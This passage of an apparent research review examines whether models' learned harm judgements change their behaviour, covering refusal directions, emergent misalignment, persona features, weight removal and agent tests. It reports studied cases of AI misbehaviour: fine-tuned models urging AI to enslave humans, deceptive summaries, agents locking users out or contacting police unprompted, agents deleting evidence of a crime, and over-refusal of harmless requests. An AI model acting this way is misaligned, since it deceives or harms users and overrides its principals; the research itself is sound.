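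Latent Guard had an advantage on the test requests because its examples came from some of the same collections. It did much worse on new data from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Llama Guard correctly labelled 92.6% of the safe messages and 47.2% of the unsafe ones, an average of about 70%. The three versions of Latent Guard averaged between 54% and 58%, while guessing would average 50%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but also flagged almost 65% of the safe ones.

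The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions also did badly on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category, while Llama Guard caught between 50% and 94%. Zhao and colleagues blame the narrow range of their examples. When they added a few examples from that dataset, such as 50, the Qwen2 version caught between 83% and 95%. But these figures cover only harmful texts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the detector labelling more texts of every kind as harmful.

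These failures are evidence against the idea that each model has one general harmfulness direction that a few hundred requests can reveal. They don't show that the models failed to recognise the harm, because a detector built from one mixture of requests could easily miss other kinds of harm if different kinds have different directions.

### Harm or grammar?

Many of the texts in OpenAI's dataset weren't clear instructions, unlike Latent Guard's examples. This fits a 2026 forum post's objection that the refusal direction mostly tracks how much a text looks like a typical instruction.

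The poster wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with two commands (for example, about making a bomb and making a candle) and two statements about the same subjects. Across nine models, scores on the poster's direction differed much more between commands and statements than between harmful and harmless subjects. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

But the poster tested a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. Its direction came from pairs of phrases that might open a reply, such as "I can't" and "Of course", with the activity averaged over all the tokens in each phrase. Arditi and colleagues instead compared the activity at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. The poster's results therefore provide little evidence about their direction.

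The poster also computed a second direction from the command pairs, to capture harmful content while holding grammar fixed. That direction hardly responded to harmful content at all, which seems like a serious problem for anyone looking for a harmfulness direction. The method may explain it, though. The poster used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Suppose each harmful command differs from its harmless twin by a shared harm component m, plus something specific to the subject, e. The differences are then

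m + e₁, m + e₂, …, m + e₂₀

Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data, which removes m and leaves the variation between subjects, such as the difference between bombs and ransomware. Unless the poster turned this step off, the method discarded the component it was meant to find. The difference of means that Zhao and colleagues used keeps m.

The poster is still right that researchers should vary grammar and harm independently, which Zhao and colleagues didn't do systematically. The inversion test answers part of the objection, since it's hard to see why making a text look more like an instruction would make a model label dimming the lights as potentially harmful. A better answer would be to compute v_harm from commands that differ in one word, then test it on statements.

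v_harm might also track word choice rather than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues that used a sparse autoencoder and also found some separation between harmfulness features and refusal features, but the harmfulness features often responded to dangerous trigger words. Testing v_harm directly on minimal pairs would show whether it does too.

### Before and after safety training

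All three models that Zhao and colleagues tested had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Even if these models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, the experiments can't show whether safety training created that representation. The next step is to repeat the experiments on the base models and on copies saved during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest following the representation through training as future work.

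The forum post did include base models, and its first direction ranked 100 harmful requests almost identically in base and chat models. But if that direction mostly tracks grammar, the agreement shows that base models recognise instructions, which isn't surprising.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a more useful comparison, between a finished Claude model and its base model. The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a model is ready to say. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activity h at one position t would affect the final layer at that position and later ones (t′), then averaged over a thousand texts:

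J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Combining J_ℓ with the model's last step, which converts activity into a score for every token, gives each token its own direction. Moving the activity along the direction for "dangerous" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "dangerous" at some point. The researchers call the activity that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25 at once, J-space. They compare it to the global workspace proposed by a theory in neuroscience, through which the brain makes selected information available to many processes.

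In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Before the user had asked for anything, the finished model's most active words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, they included "safe". The base model's words at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, yet the two models gave similar answers. In this and other prompts about hazards, such concepts tended to appear in the base model only once it was writing the reply.

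So later training seems to have changed when the concept of danger becomes available to the model, more than whether the model has it. Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction, where we might expect this change to show up. A base model might therefore score lower on their test even if it could recognise the harm. The change would still support the weak reading of the argument, because a concept that is available sooner could influence more of what follows. But turning a base model into Claude involves much more than teaching it to refuse, so we can't attribute the difference to refusal training.

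### A possible test of availability

The Jacobian lens can also help to distinguish concepts that a model can use in many tasks from ones that a probe can merely read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits the activity that represents a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. In a test where Claude had to think of an item from a category and name it, replacing the inside part with another item's put that item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for replacing the much larger outside part.

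A probe for theft might therefore succeed by reading the large part that has little effect on what the model can report. One could split Zhao and colleagues' v_harm in the same way to see which part changes the answers in the inversion test and which causes refusals. The code is public, and the lens works on open models.

Another experiment suggests that classification may not require a concept to be in the J-space. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

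If classifying harmful content is like classifying sentiment, a model could learn to do it without making the concept of harm available to other tasks. This is perhaps the best reason in these results to doubt the access step. But the 14 tasks didn't include harm classification, and some harm labels require more reasoning than sentiment labels do. For example, a model may have to work out whose umbrella a man thought he was taking before it can decide whether he stole it.

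A concept can also enter the J-space only when a question requires it. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer. So if "theft" doesn't appear while a model sorts cases, the concept might still be available for other tasks, and the test has to include those tasks too.

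The experiment that reused one swap (such as China for France) across several questions included no legal or moral concepts. "Fraud" appears among the active words in some examples, including one in which a Claude model passed off its own approval as a human's, but that shows only that the lens could read it.

A legal version wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give the model an account of someone leaving with an umbrella, replace "theft" with "gift" in the model's activity, then ask whether the umbrella has to go back, what a prosecutor would charge and whether a witness should call the police. If one swap changed all three answers appropriately, the concept would be available to all three tasks. Comparing how often such swaps succeed before and after classification training would test the weak reading directly. Many legal concepts take a phrase to express, and the researchers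 also describe ways to extend the method to phrases.

They did test moral concepts in a different way. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on unfinished tasks, each followed by a question inviting reflection and then an answer based on Anthropic's principles for Claude. They trained it to write only these answers. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had invented a software bug. It was asked to summarise the progress so far, but not to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real).

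After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. In a second test, where hidden instructions told the model to deceive users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so these concepts probably influenced the model's behaviour before training too.

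This is the clearest evidence here that a moral concept strengthened by training on one task can affect another. However, the model was trained to write whole paragraphs about what honesty required in a particular situation. Labelling content as harmful or harmless involves far less, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on labels would have the same effect.

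## Cases where a learned judgement changed other behaviour

Researchers could test the use step directly by training a model only to label content as harmful or harmless, then checking whether it refused more requests, wrote less harmful text or gave different advice than before. No published study seems to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from models that learned to express opinions or to act, rather than to label content.

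### What one-token verdicts changed

In the closest case, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 chat models to answer a question about a conversation by outputting a single token, 1 or 0 (*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*). In one dataset of 50,000 artificial conversations, the question was whether the user wanted help with hacking, online fraud or something similar. Only the 1 or 0 counted in training, so the models got no practice at refusing or at writing longer answers.

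After training on the labels, the smallest model gave better verdicts when it reasoned in writing first, which it hadn't practised. Its AUC on this task rose from 0.84 to 0.94. Martin and Roger also asked for summaries of records in which an AI agent had done something nobody requested during a coding job. The trained model mentioned the extra action about as often as before, but more often described it as suspicious.

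So one-token labels can change what a model writes, which is the most direct support available for the use step. But the model wrote the summaries under instructions to look for sabotage and hidden goals, so it was still classifying, in sentences instead of labels. To refuse a request or warn a user about a plan, it would have to apply the judgement without being asked to.

A model trained to answer "Is this a cyber attack?" began to answer yes, wrongly, about chemical harms and misinformation, as if the question were about harm in general. Martin and Roger also asked the model whether the user was French. On conversations like the training ones, it repeatedly answered yes when the user wanted something harmful, although it had answered this question correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems.

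In the French example, training on one task clearly affected another, but the model was still answering the old question rather than using a concept of harm to answer the new one. Anyone who runs the direct test will have to rule out the same effect, since a model might refuse more often just because training has made it more likely to flag things. A comparison model trained on unrelated labels would help. Martin and Roger trained one on film reviews, and it improved a surprising amount on one of their tests, partly because the original model's scores were badly calibrated.

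They also measured general knowledge and instruction-following before and after training on the harm labels, and found almost no change. Neither test counts refusals. Measuring them would only require sending the model the same harmful requests before and after training.

Developers who have trained one model both to judge and to write haven't relied on the judging to improve the writing. Google's dialogue model in *LaMDA* (2022) learned to write replies and to rate their safety. It wrote several candidate replies, rated each one, and discarded those that scored below a threshold. If learning to rate had been enough to make the replies safe, it would have discarded few of them. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, in *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, propose training a model to output a special warning token when it writes something harmful. They chose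 this partly to avoid large changes to the rest of its output, so they evidently expected that a model could learn to recognise harm without writing very differently. *SDGO* (2025) adds a reward for acting on the model's own verdict and a penalty for answering harmfully when the model has judged the request harmful.

### Teaching a religion without teaching refusals

Learning to argue for a moral view has a stronger effect on a model's other behaviour. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) asked whether a model that learns to say "X is bad" will refuse to help with X.

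Murder and fraud would make poor test cases. Web text now contains many conversations in which chatbots refuse to help with them, so a base model that learns to act like a chatbot may copy those refusals. 1a3orn therefore trained a base model from the company Mistral, with 12 billion parameters, to speak as a Catholic. The 6,000 training examples came from three sources:

- 45% were ordinary factual questions with helpful answers.
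- 45% were questions that brought out Catholic beliefs, such as whether the Church should change its view of abortion. The model answered as a believer and never refused.
- 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, for example because the question was gibberish or required live information. 1a3orn read through about 320 of these to check that none appealed to right and wrong.

The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a Catholic might object to, such as a request for arguments that abortion is good. It refused only 8% of 40 requests that were meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. One of these refusals was arguably correct, because it concerned a defence of Communism, which the Church teaches against.

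Without the non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. With 40 requests, chance could easily move either refusal rate by ten points or more. But the 95% intervals are roughly 65% to 90% with the non-moral refusals and 9% to 32% without them, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The gap suggests that the Catholic answers supplied the judgement, but that the model also needed examples of refusing. When asked for three reasons why abortion is good, the model without refusal examples said that abortion is not good, listed three arguments that supporters give, and ended by saying that abortion is always wrong. The automated judge counted this as compliance, even though the judgement had affected the answer. The 17% figure leaves out such effects.

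1a3orn didn't report results for a model trained only on the ordinary questions and the non-moral refusals. The weak reading of the four-step argument depends on a comparison with such a model, which might refuse some of the same requests. It probably wouldn't refuse many, since few ordinary chatbots refuse to write an essay on the benefits of contraception.

The base model's training data presumably included many examples of Catholics refusing to do things. To avoid these examples, 1a3orn invented a religion, Gramenism, which worships God as a blade of grass and forbids monoculture, including single-grain bread and lawns with only one kind of grass. 1a3orn trained the model on some 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about Gramenism, mixed with the same number of other examples. The model then refused about 60% of requests that would violate Gramenist teaching.

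Copying is a less likely explanation for this, because no Gramenist had ever refused anything. But some of the model's responses fit the religion loosely or contradicted it. When a user wanted to plant a monoculture lawn, the model declined, saying the answer would be "harmful or misleading information", and didn't mention grass or diversity. When another user wanted a recipe for single-grain bread, it supplied one and praised the bread for honouring the unity of one grain, the opposite of what it had learned. 1a3orn expects larger models to make fewer mistakes like this.

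1a3orn calls all the results preliminary. They come from two small models. An automated judge scored the answers, but its scores for the Catholic model matched 1a3orn's impression from reading examples. 1a3orn also doubts that refusals in commercial chatbots come from a coherent ethical view, since companies train models on a mixture of legal caution, safety policy and real ethical concern.

The training also differed from classification in two ways. The model wrote whole paragraphs that connected each prohibition to its reasons, while a label only marks something as forbidden. The model also wrote as a religious believer, which labelling does not require.

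Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, offer some evidence that the reasons given for refusing matter. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. Those 256 answers kept only a stock refusal phrase in one version, only the explanation of what was wrong in another, and both in a third. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests containing alarming words.

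| Training answers | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Refusal phrase and reasons | 2% | 39–41% |
| Reasons only | 2–6% | 60–71% |

All three versions taught the model to withhold help, so this experiment can't show whether learning to judge requests would by itself lead the model to refuse them. It does show that the form of the training answer affects which features of a request the model responds to. Reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". When trained on reasons that named the act, the model complied with 72% to 80% of the harmless lookalikes. A bare "harmful" label is closer to the stock refusal phrase than to these explanations, so a model trained on such labels might also rely heavily on alarming words.

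### Bad code and broader misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the best-known example of narrow training with broad effects in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

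It also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice to people with everyday problems. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

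This result matters for the use step because of the control experiments. Models didn't become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. In the original training the assistant was secretly putting the user at risk, while in the second control it was doing what the user wanted. This resembles the man with the umbrella, whose act is theft or a mistake depending on what he knows. If the training affected other behaviour only when the act was wrong, the model must have responded to something close to wrongness.

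The referees of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* disagreed about this in comments that *Nature* published in a peer review file. One thought that training had in effect inferred the motives behind the code and strengthened them. Another thought that the educational requests might just be strong benign cues that kept the model's usual behaviour in place, without the model perceiving any deception. That referee also pointed out that insecure code often contains words like "exploit" and "kill", and wanted a control with these words in harmless code, which would be a good test of whether the model was using the words as a shortcut.

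The sceptical referee also argued that the effect was unsurprising, because earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal and the training might simply have weakened that direction. Betley and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models they had trained to comply with such requests didn't show the same broad misbehaviour.

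The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. On a further 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was only about 6%, and the referee noted that other models stayed at around 3% or less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, collecting more than a million answers. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

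The two studies also disagree about timing. Betley and colleagues, who followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training, concluded that stopping early wouldn't reliably prevent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master the coding task before they become misaligned, so stopping early does work. With GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed about 77% of the misalignment and kept about 98% of the task performance. If that is right, a model can learn a narrow task without the wider change, and transfer is at most a likely side effect of heavy training.

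Refusal training doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, though they had to put their questions inside the code for a web application because the model answered everything with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training on bad advice. So pretraining could supply whatever notion of wrongdoing the fine-tuning drew on.

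These models all learned by doing something wrong rather than by labelling it. An experiment closer to classification would train a model only to label code as secure or insecure, then test whether it wrote safer code and behaved differently on other tasks.

### Models that describe their own training

Training a model to act in a certain way can also change its judgements. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two economic options, without ever describing the choices as risky. The model then described itself as bold and willing to take risks. Models trained on insecure code similarly said that their code was insecure. Training on a behaviour had therefore made a description of it available to another task. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained to react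 in a certain way also took on the beliefs that would explain the reaction.

Models' descriptions of themselves are usually much less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions barely correlated with its behaviour (0.04). With more information the correlation was 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better, at 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect how AI systems tend to behave, and very little of how each model differs from the others.

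The two findings are compatible. Fine-tuning on thousands of risky choices gives a model one strong and unusual habit, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* mostly concerns ordinary behaviour that many models share. *Strangers to Themselves* also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour. For the use step, the risky-choice result shows that a trained habit and a general concept can become connected. It doesn't show that a model that had only learned to label other people's choices as risky would take fewer risks.

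### Reporting wrongdoing

Claude Opus 4 appeared to act on a concept of crime in tests before its release in May 2025. Anthropic's system card, which reports on those tests, describes scenarios in which the model worked as an agent and found that its users were doing something seriously wrong. If it also had access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing evidence to journalists and the police. According to the card, earlier Claude models did this too, but less readily.

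Pretraining and the prompt may be enough to make Claude report fraud it finds in a company's files. Probes can separate moral from neutral text even in base models, and novels and newspapers contain many stories about employees who discover fraud. When the instructions call for boldness and the model has an email account, the obvious way to continue such a story is for the model to report the fraud. This behaviour would be a clear case of all four steps if refusal training had taught Claude what crime is and Claude had then applied that concept to the files.

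Language models refuse some harmful requests before any refusal training. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested base models from three families and found that they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Some of these refusals probably copy chatbot responses in the web text, as 1a3orn warns, but the models still learned them from text rather than from labels.

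Later tests make the crime explanation less convincing. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model puts another through test scenarios, and used it to compare models from several companies. Whether the models reported wrongdoing depended a good deal on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether leaders of the company in the scenario were involved. Some models also tried to report conduct that the scenario presented as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. A model with a good concept of crime shouldn't report such conduct. These models seem instead to have matched the scenarios to a kind of story in which someone finds secret documents and has to tell the world.

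Researchers could test what refusal training contributes by running the same scenarios on two copies of a model that differ only in that training. If both copies reported fraud equally often, refusal training wouldn't explain the behaviour. Including matched legal and illegal versions of the same conduct would show whether either copy was responding to whether the conduct was illegal.

### A concept or a character

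Many of these results have a rival explanation, which is that training selects a character and the character's other traits come with it. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, offers this explanation and gives the example of chatbots that say, when pressed, that they feel more female than male. No company trained them to say this. On his account, they learned to play a helpful assistant, which people stereotypically imagine as a woman.

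1a3orn explains the effect of the non-moral refusals similarly. Someone who tries to answer every question, even gibberish, is abnormally compliant and would be unlikely to object on moral grounds either. A few refusals of gibberish make the character more like a normal person, who sometimes refuses.

A small calculation shows how this differs from learning a concept. Suppose that a language model can play several characters and that training changes how likely it is to play each one:

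P(behaviour) = Σ P(character | training) × P(behaviour | character)

If a malicious character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against an honest one, and each piece of unrequested insecure code is twice as likely to come from the malicious character, ten such examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and make the two characters about equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code, the honest character will write it too, so the odds don't change. Real training doesn't update probabilities this neatly, but the calculation matches the pattern in Betley and colleagues' controls.

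If the character explanation is right, training on labels alone should have little effect on other behaviour, even if the model learns the concept perfectly. An honest person and a thief would both label the umbrella account correctly, so a correct label is almost no evidence of which of them wrote it.

The best evidence that traits can come as a bundle is *Behavioral Couplings* (2026). The study first taught two models three made-up profiles, one of which combined a love of owls with a love of acacia trees. It then trained the models on one trait from a profile, such as the love of owls. The other trait appeared in 25% to 93% of answers across both models and all three profiles, but never after only one of the two stages of training. Acacias aren't part of the concept of an owl, so the models must have learned the link from the profile rather than through a shared concept.

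Emergent misalignment may work in the same way, with villains from fiction and the internet as the profiles. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified features inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters and found that one of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. This is easier to explain if the bad training changed which character the model adopted than if it rebuilt the model's concepts. The sceptical *Nature* referee thought the evidence for personas was too weak, because only a minority of answers were misaligned and the model didn't consistently behave like a villain.

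A model still needs concepts to play a character. It can't play a Catholic who refuses to argue for contraception unless it can tell that a request is about contraception. Some evidence also suggests that moral representations affect choices directly. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered five models along a moral direction, which changed the actions they chose, though the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, shifted the opposite way from the other four. In those four, adding the moral direction had more effect than adding an equally strong direction for non-moral goodness. The two explanations therefore differ mainly over whether training changes the concept itself or the character that acts on it.

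Gramenism would be a good way to separate the effect of endorsing a prohibition from the effect of learning to classify by it, because a base model knows nothing about Gramenism. One copy of the model would learn to speak as a believer, as in 1a3orn's experiment. Another would learn the same prohibitions as an outsider, by labelling acts as permitted or forbidden for Gramenists without endorsing the prohibitions. Both would be trained on the same non-moral refusals. Once the two copies could classify new cases equally well, researchers would ask each for help planting a monoculture lawn.

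If both refused, knowing the rule would be enough to change behaviour, as the four-step argument requires. If only the believer refused, the character explanation would be better. The second result seems more likely, because a lecturer in religious studies can know exactly what Gramenists forbid and still tell somebody which grass seed to buy.

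## Cases where recognising harm and acting on it come apart

Some chatbots help with requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. *SDGO* reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified 100% of a set of harmful requests when asked to judge them, but resisted only 21% when asked to respond. The judgement may not be available to the part of the model that generates answers, or it may be available but have no effect on the answer.

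### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched chat models for the individual weights that contribute most to harmful answers. They set those weights to zero and checked which other abilities remained.

They began with 412 harmful requests and the answers each model gave when its refusals were disabled. For each pair, the loss L is −log P(answer | request), so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write that answer. Each weight W then gets a score, averaged over the pairs:

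I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, so setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer slightly less likely. The weights with the most negative scores contribute most to harmful answers.

Some of these weights also matter for ordinary tasks. To avoid removing those, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions with answers. This time they ignored the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction is probably important. They removed a weight only if it ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

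The table shows the effect on two models. The refusal rates come from plain requests. In the other tests involving harm, the researchers kept the models from refusing, because a refusal would hide what a model could do.

| | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 14B before | Qwen2.5 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
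| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Qwen's harmfulness score started low because the model still refused many requests. When the researchers disabled its refusals more thoroughly, it scored 0.64, and removing the weights could cut that score by about 95%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect on any model.

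Orgad and colleagues say that recognition and explanation largely survived. This is fair for harmful requests, but the altered Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Both models also refused much more often. In 91% of cases, Qwen refused even to say whether a request was harmful, until the researchers prevented it from refusing. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The explanation scores are weaker evidence than the detection scores, because the researchers told the model in the prompt that the request was harmful and asked only why.

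The knowledge needed for harmful answers mostly remained in the models. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, and 30 examples are far too few to teach a model about every kind of harm in the test. Some of the restored answers were formatted like harmful answers but contained nothing usable.

### One ability or many

The same weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. The researchers identified weights using one type of harmful answer, such as malware, after filtering out examples that overlapped with the type they meant to test. Removing these weights also substantially reduced other types of harmful output, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

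It's less clear that the weights these kinds of harm share represent a general concept of harm. Harmless financial advice also got worse, and the researchers think this is because it resembles topics that models have learned to refuse. The shared weights could therefore reflect what developers forbid. Zhao and colleagues found fairly distinct harmfulness directions for different categories in Qwen2, so the shared weights may have more to do with writing forbidden answers than with judging them.

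The method doesn't isolate every ability. When Orgad and colleagues used it to remove factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell roughly in proportion, because harmful writing depends on general knowledge.

The researchers also looked for the weights behind refusing harmful requests, explaining harm and detecting it. They measured the overlap between each pair of sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Every value was below 0.033, so two sets of 1,000 weights each would share fewer than 64.

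These abilities could still share one concept of harm, because separate weights for writing, refusing, explaining and detecting could all read the same representation from the residual stream. Similarly, someone with a broken right hand can't write the word "theft" but can still say it, even though writing and speaking use the same knowledge of the word.

The Qwen results give this reading some support. After the researchers removed its detection weights, the model almost always said "no" when asked whether a request was harmful, even for harmful requests. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests, and its explanations of harm scored 4.5 out of 5. If it had lost its only concept of harm, its refusal rate should have fallen sharply too. More likely, it had lost something closer to the ability to answer "yes".

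These results can't rule out that each ability has its own copy of the concept. But Zhao and colleagues changed both refusals and answers to questions about harm by adding a single harmfulness direction, which is hard to explain if the copies are entirely separate. The abilities also affect one another despite the small overlap. When Orgad and colleagues removed Qwen's refusal weights, its detection of harmful requests fell from 99% to 63%. A cruder method that removed about 2,600 times as many weights lowered it to 18%. The model then explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase was ambiguous and might refer to software from pirate ships.

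The scoring method would also tend to miss a shared concept, because it ranks weights one at a time. If a concept is spread over many weights that each have a small effect, none of them might rank near the top. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers. Those weights aren't sufficient, since a model that keeps only them stops working.

When the researchers kept the original Llama from refusing, it wrote harmful answers even though it could recognise 99% of harmful requests. The altered Llama recognised at least as many but wrote almost no harmful answers. Since both models recognised harm about equally well, recognition can't explain the difference in their output. The ability to recognise harm may still be available to a model when it writes, but these results are evidence that the model doesn't use it automatically.

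### What preference training changed

Orgad and colleagues also followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. The model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers. It then went through preference training, in which it saw two answers to the same request and became more likely to give the preferred one. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

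After each of the last three training stages, the researchers measured how far removing the weights could reduce harmful output without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. With refusals disabled, the reduction was 38.5% after imitation, 94.1% after preference training and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. When they disabled refusals less thoroughly, the reduction after imitation was 82.4%. So after imitation, removing the weights reduced harmful output mostly by making the model refuse more. From preference training onwards, it also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

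This is some evidence that safety training changes more than refusal. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, reached only 39.7% on the same test. But each later copy of OLMo had also had more training overall, so the researchers say a controlled study is needed to show that preference training itself caused the change.

Preference training resembles classification in that someone has labelled one answer better than another. But it uses those labels to change which answers the model writes, so we would expect it to affect the model's writing. Training a model only to output "harmful" or "harmless" does not directly reward changes in its other answers.

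It would also be useful to know whether recognising harm and writing harmful answers were more closely linked before safety training. The OLMo experiment separated harmful writing from trivia, and the researchers compared all four abilities only in finished chat models.

They used the same method on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. For each of three narrow subjects (bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice), they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and used its answers to another 1,000 questions to find the weights that mattered. They then removed those weights from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning.

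The altered models learned to give the bad advice just as well, but misbehaved less on unrelated questions. Removing weights found with one subject often reduced the misbehaviour caused by training on another. Removing the weights for harmful answers reduced it only sometimes, and by much less. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained to comply with harmful requests don't show the same broad misbehaviour. If one concept of harm drove both harmful answers and broad misbehaviour, we would expect removing either set of weights to reduce both.

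### Knowing that and knowing how

Orgad and colleagues connect their results to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. A judge can know that picking a lock to rob a house is burglary without knowing how to pick one. The altered models are a little like the judge, because they can explain why malware is dangerous but can no longer write it.

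Philosophers still dispute the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Finding that a model uses separate weights for each wouldn't settle the dispute, since a model could also store two facts in different places.

Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that also leaves out the disposition to act on what one knows, which matters most for the use step. A locksmith with a law degree knows how to pick the lock and knows that it would be burglary, but we can't infer from this whether he will do it.

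### Covering up a crime

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put AI agents in roughly that position. Each of 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency bank. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud by the chief executive, goes to confront him, and then writes to a colleague that he is stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and asks it to delete everything the employee sent.

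The researchers ran each model ten times and classified all 160 responses by hand. The models deleted the evidence in 105 of them. Twelve models did so in at least half of their runs, and four never did. Models from the same company also differed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten runs, while its newer GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten.

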